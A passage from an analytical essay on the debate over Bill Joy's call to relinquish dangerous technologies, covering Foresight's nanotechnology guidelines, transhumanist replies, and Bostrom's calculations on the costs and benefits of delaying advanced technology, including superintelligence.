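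Ray Kurzweil accepted relinquishment in principle but disagreed with Joy about its scope, which he called its "granularity." He thought it impossible to give up nanotechnology as a whole because it was the end result of many separate industries making things smaller, not a single project. He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead and gave Foresight's rule against replication in nature as an example. He also suggested banning replicators that carry their own codes. This is stricter than the published guidelines, which allow such codes if the designer encrypts them.

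The 99.99 percent objection also applies to Kurzweil's ban and Freitas's moratorium, because a terrorist can ignore a narrow rule as easily as a broad one. But they improve on Joy's proposal by letting everyone else keep the knowledge and tools to respond. Fine-grained relinquishment therefore depends on whether a defence would work.

Kurzweil's evidence that safeguards would work came from computer viruses. Defences had kept the damage from viruses to less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefits of computing, despite early fears that they would destroy the networks they spread through. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses do not kill people, and argued that a lethal threat would deter some potential attackers and provoke a much stronger response. A weakness of the comparison is that antivirus companies learn from outbreaks that have already done harm, and engineers can restore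 a damaged network, but nobody could restore a destroyed biosphere.

### The shield and the determined attacker

Joy had anticipated the argument for defences. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed an active shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that nothing could prevent such a shield from developing an autoimmune disorder and attacking the biosphere.

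Freitas's calculations give an idea of how extensive a shield might have to be. He thought an attacker would do best to let replicators multiply quietly and then switch them to destruction. Defenders have several advantages during the quiet phase. They can stockpile machines in advance, their machines do not have to hide or reproduce, and it takes less effort to disable a complex machine than to build one. Once the destruction begins, only the stockpile remains fully useful, so early detection is vital. In one of his illustrations, inspecting every non-bacterial cell on Earth about once a year would take around 10²¹ robots.

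His preference for defenders that cannot copy themselves reduces the danger Joy described, because a faulty fleet could not grow. But 10²¹ machines with access to the inside of living cells could still do enormous harm if their design were flawed or someone took control of them.

Foresight's fullest reply came six years later, in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006). Jacobstein conceded that skilled attackers could turn an artificial immune system against itself, as happens in autoimmune disease. He argued that immune defences were still useful, since evolution had favoured them for millions of years despite their faults. He wanted several independent layers of security and expected a continuing contest between attack and defence.

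The analogy with evolution is less reassuring than Jacobstein suggested. Natural immune systems improved because individuals with poor ones died while others survived to reproduce. There is only one biosphere, so a shield that protects it cannot improve this way. His case for layered defenses is better, because the other layers can still work if one fails, provided that no single fault or intruder can disable them all.

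Jacobstein also admitted that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls. Reynolds had reached a similar conclusion in 2003, when he called abuse a bigger problem than accidents and argued that built-in safety would probably prevent accidents but could only help limit abuse. Both men still saw value in a professional code, since colleagues who take it seriously may notice misconduct that a government inspector would miss. If nobody notices an attacker, however, Foresight's position depends on the kind of shield that Joy thought too dangerous to build.

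### Manufacturing without replicators

By 2004 Foresight had concluded that manufacturers did not need replicators. Eric Drexler and Chris Phoenix made the case that year in their paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. According to the institute's summary, self-replicating assemblers would be needlessly inefficient and complicated. Manufacturers could instead fix specialised nanoscale tools inside a factory, where they would make small parts and join them into larger ones, as conveyor belts and assembly robots do. The tools could also make more tools. A machine removed from the factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket".

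Extropians were already familiar with the idea. In *design complexity of assemblers*, Bradbury (2002) told their e-mail list that a self-replicating assembler would be vastly harder to build than an assembly line.

Version 4 of the guidelines, which Jacobstein presented at a Foresight conference in September 2004, reflected the new view. He had rewritten them as scorecards on which developers, companies and regulators could rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. Designers would score well if their manufacturing systems used no self-replicating machines. The older rules on vitamins and encryption still applied to any replicators that someone built anyway.

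This change removes the commercial motive for building the most dangerous machines, so a voluntary code is more likely to work. But it also means that a ban limited to replicators would sacrifice very few of nanotechnology's benefits, which weakens the claim that relinquishment must sacrifice them. Foresight still repeated the 99.99 percent argument in 2004 and 2006. In the 2006 version, Jacobstein accepted that treaties might be suitable for particular nanotechnological weapons, and he left room for replicators without full autonomy in a defensive system. Joy and Kurzweil had both commented on the previous version.

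The code had little visible effect on industry or government. Zyvex was the first company to support it, but two of the company's scientists had helped write it. Jacobstein acknowledged that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had made acceptance of the code difficult. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill that, according to Freitas and Merkle, called for a study of safety standards for self-replicating machines, encryption and defensive technologies. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

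Many scientists doubted that the feared machines were possible. In 2000 the roboticist Rodney Brooks compared worrying about escaped nanomachines to worrying about the side effects of time travel, and the chemist George Whitesides said that nobody could build a self-replicating robot of any size. An editor at the Foresight Institute complained that such critics judged the future by what engineers could already do. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a 2020 history of self-replicating machines, describes a field that has branched into many new applications. But as of December 2026 nobody is known to have built a general-purpose molecular assembler, let alone a nonbiological replicator that can feed on the natural environment. Foresight's safeguards are therefore untested, and the absence of gray goo is not evidence that they work.

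### The 1918 influenza genome

Kurzweil had pointed out in 2000 that the broadcast architecture could not make the replicators that already exist in biology safe, because organisms carry their own instructions. In October 2005 he and Joy took the same side after government and university scientists reconstructed the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic and published its full genome in GenBank, an online database. In a *New York Times* article excerpted by Boing Boing (2005), Kurzweil and Joy called this "extremely foolish". They described the genome as essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction, and argued that making and releasing the virus would be easier than building an atomic bomb from a published design, because it required no plutonium or enriched uranium.

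Kurzweil and Joy did not ask scientists to stop studying influenza. In a passage reproduced by Politech (2005), a technology and politics mailing list, they suggested researchers could publish particular findings, such as a mutation that might help explain the virus's virulence, without releasing the complete genetic recipe. According to the Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication*, they also wanted scientific organisations to agree internationally on limits to such publications, and called for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against biological viruses.

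Both men could support this without abandoning what they had written in 2000, when Joy had wanted limits on dangerous knowledge and Kurzweil had wanted any limits to be narrow. Joy's support for defensive research is more surprising, given his hostility to shields, but unlike those shields, vaccines and antiviral drugs do not patrol the biosphere or copy themselves. Their agreement came too late to keep this genome secret because anyone could already download it.

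## The argument that posthuman descendants are worth having

Joy thought that even if people avoided plagues and gray goo, they might lose their humanity by merging with machines. He described the dream that people would gradually replace themselves with robotic technology and reach near immortality by downloading their minds into it. He doubted that they would still be themselves afterwards, or even human, and thought it far more likely "that the robots would in no sense be our children". Because his objection covered people who had become machines, transhumanists could not answer it just by promising that humans would merge with robots instead of losing to them.

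### Replacement or merger

Hans Moravec accepted that machines would replace humans and regarded them as humanity's "mind children". Max More wanted people to absorb the new technology and become posthuman themselves, with capacities far beyond those of humans today. An unnamed writer drew this distinction in a post to the extropians' list on 13 March 2000, before reading Joy's article. The writer said that extropians would not support a world of mindless gray goo or one where a biotechnological mistake killed everyone, but that they accepted that humanity might change a great deal within a century and might even cease to be biological. Many people would consider that no better than extinction. Moravec, in the writer's account, went further and would not mind if no present-day human survived.

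The author defended Moravec by comparing mind children with biological ones. Most people would not fight their children "tooth and nail" to avoid an early exit from the Earth, so anyone who would fight intelligent machines needs a better reason than "mindless genetic programming". The comparison is weak because parents accept that their children will outlive them, but have no duty to let their children kill them or take everything they need to live. Moravec thought governments could support humans on the proceeds of robot labour, perhaps for a long while, but he showed little concern for how people would fare. According to *The Extropian Creed*, he told the writer Mark Dery in 1993 that humans would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

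Moravec's view also requires the machines to have lives that matter. At the 1998 meeting that first alarmed Joy, the philosopher John Searle told Kurzweil that robots could not be conscious. If Searle was right, nobody in a world of mind children could enjoy living in it.

Writing for the Extropy Institute, More rejected Moravec's "apartheid of human and machine" and preferred Kurzweil's forecast of gradual augmentation. In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) later described present humans as a stage between their animal heritage and a "posthuman synthesis" with their technology. Readers can miss his disagreement with Moravec because "posthuman" has a broad meaning. In version 2.1 of the Transhumanist FAQ, Bostrom (2003) applied the word to wholly artificial intelligences as well as to beings that begin as humans, namely enhanced "uploads" (minds transferred to computers) and people who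 had accumulated many augmentations.

### Identity and consent

Moravec does not answer Joy's worry about identity, because he accepts that the successors will be someone else. More had left the problem for a later reply, but Bostrom took it up in *Transhumanist Values* (2003). He granted that some posthuman lives might be so unlike ours that nobody could enter one and remain the same person. But education can transform a mind, and a cure can add decades to a life, without ending the person. Bostrom thought extra capacities would not easily end someone's existence if most of their important memories, activities and feelings remained. He added that people can value things besides their own survival, and might accept a change that preserved only part of themselves.

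This is a reasonable answer for moderate enhancement, but it works less well for Joy's example, downloading. An upload might keep all of someone's memories, but Bostrom expected uploads to make back-up copies, and two copies running at once can hardly both be the original person. Joy's friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That may be true, but getting used to a change doesn't show that someone is still the same person.

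More's reply handles consent better. His principles allow people to improve others only by voluntary means, and the FAQ expresses hope for a world that respects the choice to remain unenhanced. Competition could make that choice hard to keep. In May 2000 Robin Hanson pointed the list to a passage in which Moravec argued that long-term survival "requires change in directions not of your own choosing", because competitors keep raising the standard. If so, even enthusiasts would not control what they became. The programmer Hal Finney, whom Hanson quoted the next day, answered that some species have hardly changed in hundreds of millions of years, and that beings who refused to change might find a niche too. Joy had quoted an opposite example from Moravec, in which northern mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years of North and South America joining.

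Joy also feared that genetic engineering could divide humanity into unequal species and so undermine the equality on which democracy rests. Bostrom wanted everyone to have the opportunity to become posthuman, and unlike Moravec, he rejected replacing existing people. He argued that painlessly killing all six billion people would be wrong even if six billion similar people took their place. But this principle does not protect unenhanced people from stronger neighbours who ignore it. More and Bostrom showed how people could become posthuman by choice, but they did not show how those who declined would remain safe.

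### Why anyone would want to be posthuman

Bostrom argued that humans may be as unable to imagine what posthumans would value as chimpanzees are to understand human philosophy or ambition. In his view, present human life covers only a small part of the possible ways of living and thinking, so some of the rest may be extremely valuable. He asked what Beethoven or Goethe might have become with another two centuries of health, but admitted that they might have turned into "rigid old grumps".

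He also responded to the objection that these would be someone else's values. He used the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when you knew it perfectly and were thinking as clearly as possible. Some posthuman goods could therefore already be human values, even though nobody can appreciate them yet.

But we don't know what posthuman lives would be like, so they could also be worse than ours. The argument therefore supports careful exploration more than speed. Bostrom himself called for incremental steps and made global security the "nonnegotiable" requirement.

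Joy disputed that near immortality was the best thing to hope for, though he did not dispute that longer lives would be attractive. Following the French writer Jacques Attali, he distinguished utopias of eternity, liberty, equality and fraternity, and he preferred fraternity, which ties each person's happiness to that of others. Max More might have replied that technology could serve fraternity too, since he wanted people to use it to "debug human nature" and refine the emotions that make them destructive. However, if such changes are voluntary, the people who most need them may be the least likely to choose them.

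### Ageing as "serial extinction"

In the second part of his essay, More argued that relinquishment would be wrong even if it were practical. He said he too worried about human extinction, and saw it happening every day, one person at a time. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity" and thought people excused them only because they had always seemed inevitable. He complained that crowds protested against genetically modified crops but nobody demonstrated for faster research on ageing. He expected later generations to look back on this complacency with horror.

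More listed cancer, heart disease, Parkinson's disease, schizophrenia and chronic pain among the conditions the new technologies might treat. He could not reconcile letting this suffering continue with any plausible ethics. Joy had acknowledged most of these benefits, and wrote that genetic engineering might soon treat or cure most diseases. They disagreed about the danger, because Joy thought nobody should pursue near immortality without considering the added risk of extinction.

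When individuals die, others carry on their projects and have children, whereas extinction also ends everything that would have followed. The phrase "serial extinction" leaves out this difference, so More's comparison of ordinary deaths to the end of the species is strongest for someone who cares only about people now alive.

More went further, writing that he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate" and that relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it improved humanity's odds. He was partly answering Joy, who had quoted Friedrich Nietzsche on the dangers of seeking truth at any price. More replied that Nietzsche liked those dangers. He quoted Nietzsche's Zarathustra, who asks how man shall be overcome while cautious people ask how man may be preserved. He also suggested reading Nietzsche's "overman" as the product of merging biology with technology. Bostrom, by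 contrast, listed Nietzsche among philosophers who had proposed low-tech means of self-improvement.

Whether More's claim is right matters more than how he reads Nietzsche. Survival is not the only thing people value, but nobody can overcome human limits after humanity is extinct, so anyone who shares More's ideals has a strong reason to protect survival first. His claim is more persuasive against a permanent ban, which could keep humanity alive but unchanged forever. His claim also raises the problem of consent again. In one of the passages More quoted, life itself declares, "Rather would I perish than forswear this." A person may take that risk alone, but More's argument would extend it to billions of people who have not agreed. Joy's proposal has a similar difficulty, since it would deny treatment to sick people who might accept the risk.

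### What a ten-year delay would cost

More did not estimate the number of deaths, but Bostrom gave a figure of 150,000 a day in a population of about six billion. At that rate, roughly 548 million people would die over ten years, equal to 9 percent of the number alive in 2000. The share of people alive in 2000 who would die is somewhat lower, because some of the dead would be children born later.

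Assume that without a delay the technology would have arrived at once, reached everyone and prevented all these deaths. Let *r* be the risk of extinction without the delay and *s* the risk with it. The share of existing people who survive is then 1 − *r* without the delay and 0.91(1 − *s*) with it, so the delay saves more of them if

0.91(1 − *s*) > 1 − *r*.

If *r* is 20 percent, *s* must be below about 12 percent, so the delay has to lower the risk by about 8 percentage points. A reduction of 9 points is enough whatever the starting risk.

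The assumption is very generous to More. No treatment for ageing was close to ready in 2000, new medicines reach poor countries slowly, and many people die in accidents and wars. If the technology had prevented only a tenth of the deaths, reducing extinction risk by less than 1 percentage point would have offset the delay. Joy had cited an estimate that the risk was 30 percent or more, so a delay that removed a third of it would have been worthwhile even on More's terms. More would have replied that relinquishment raises the risk. If it does, no calculation of this kind can justify it.

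### People who do not yet exist

The result changes enormously if future generations count. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that each second's delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, would lose the potential for more than ten trillion biological human lives. If computers ran the minds instead, the figure would be about 10²⁹.

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians who want to maximise total well-being should put safety ahead of speed, even though this looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses a tiny fraction of the future while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, and he concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay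 is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a hundred million, whereas the 9-point threshold for existing people is about nine million times as high.

But Bostrom's conclusion does not show that Joy was right. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. A permanent ban on the technologies needed to settle other worlds would lose most of the future that extinction would. Bostrom's argument supports waiting until development is safer, but Joy set no date or condition for ending relinquishment.

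In the same paper Bostrom noted that someone concerned only with existing people would have to weigh catastrophe against death from old age, and so would give more weight to speed. He developed this case for artificial intelligence more than two decades later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compared never building superintelligence with launching it at once. He assumed that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

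1,400(1 − *x*) > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on rejuvenation. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, it would fall to 33 percent.

Bostrom then asked how long to wait if safety research steadily reduces the danger. These are some of his results, without any discount for benefits that come later:

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
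|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Even without counting future generations, then, a delay of about a decade can be right if the danger is high and research reduces it at a moderate rate. With realistic death rates, the right delay would probably be longer. Bostrom assumed that 2.5 percent of people die every year, which gives them an average of 40 more years. At that rate, 22 percent of them would die during a ten-year delay. But he also put deaths at 170,000 a day, which is less than 1 percent of the world's population a year. Most people now alive will die later than he assumed, so fewer would die during a short delay.

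Bostrom observed that no single launch date suits everyone, because the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose than people who are young and comfortable. He also listed ways a pause could backfire. These included evasion and tyranny, which More had already raised against Joy, but Bostrom added that a temporary halt could become "permanent relinquishment". He endorsed no particular policy, but summed up a possible lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability and be ready to pause briefly before full deployment, when they have an actual system to test.

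In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called this kind of argument for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that existing people care about the world continuing as well as about their own lifespans. This objection is serious because life expectancy does not measure a person's interest in their grandchildren or humanity's future. Bostrom acknowledged the limits of his approach in a note to the version he posted online, explaining that he had planned a second analysis based on minimising existential risk but had set it aside for future work that might never get done. His 2026 results address a different question from his 2003 results, so they do not overturn them.

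### The changing Transhumanist Declaration

Transhumanists had recognised both concerns before Joy wrote. On 27 March 1998 Bostrom circulated *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* (1998), a draft on which More, Sandberg, Pearce and others had commented. Its third clause expressed the belief that people are more likely to benefit from new technology if they are open to it than if they try to ban it. The fifth clause stated that it would be tragic if "ill-motivated technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions" prevented the benefits, and also tragic if a disaster or war involving advanced technology ended intelligent life. Twelve days later Bostrom announced a version renamed the *Transhumanist Declaration* (1998).

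In March 2009, the board of Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association, adopted a revised version of *The Transhumanist Declaration*, by Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998). The revised version has no clause on bans. It acknowledges that "not all change is progress" and makes reducing existential risks an urgent priority that deserves heavy funding.

The clause on bans disappeared from the Declaration between the March 1998 draft and the 2009 text. According to the organisation's introductory note, several authors and organisations modified the Declaration over the years, but the note gives no date or reason for this change. There is no good reason to credit Joy, since the 1998 draft had already named extinction as a tragedy, and Bostrom's work on existential risk, which he had been publishing since 2002, could equally have influenced the revision.

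The board dropped the clause without endorsing relinquishment. The 2009 text still favours wide personal choice about enhancement, and it lists reducing existential risk and preserving life and health as urgent priorities, without ranking them. It also recognises responsibilities to "generations that will exist in the future". Read literally, that phrase covers people who will actually be born, but not the merely possible people on whose numbers the argument in *Astronomical Waste* depends.
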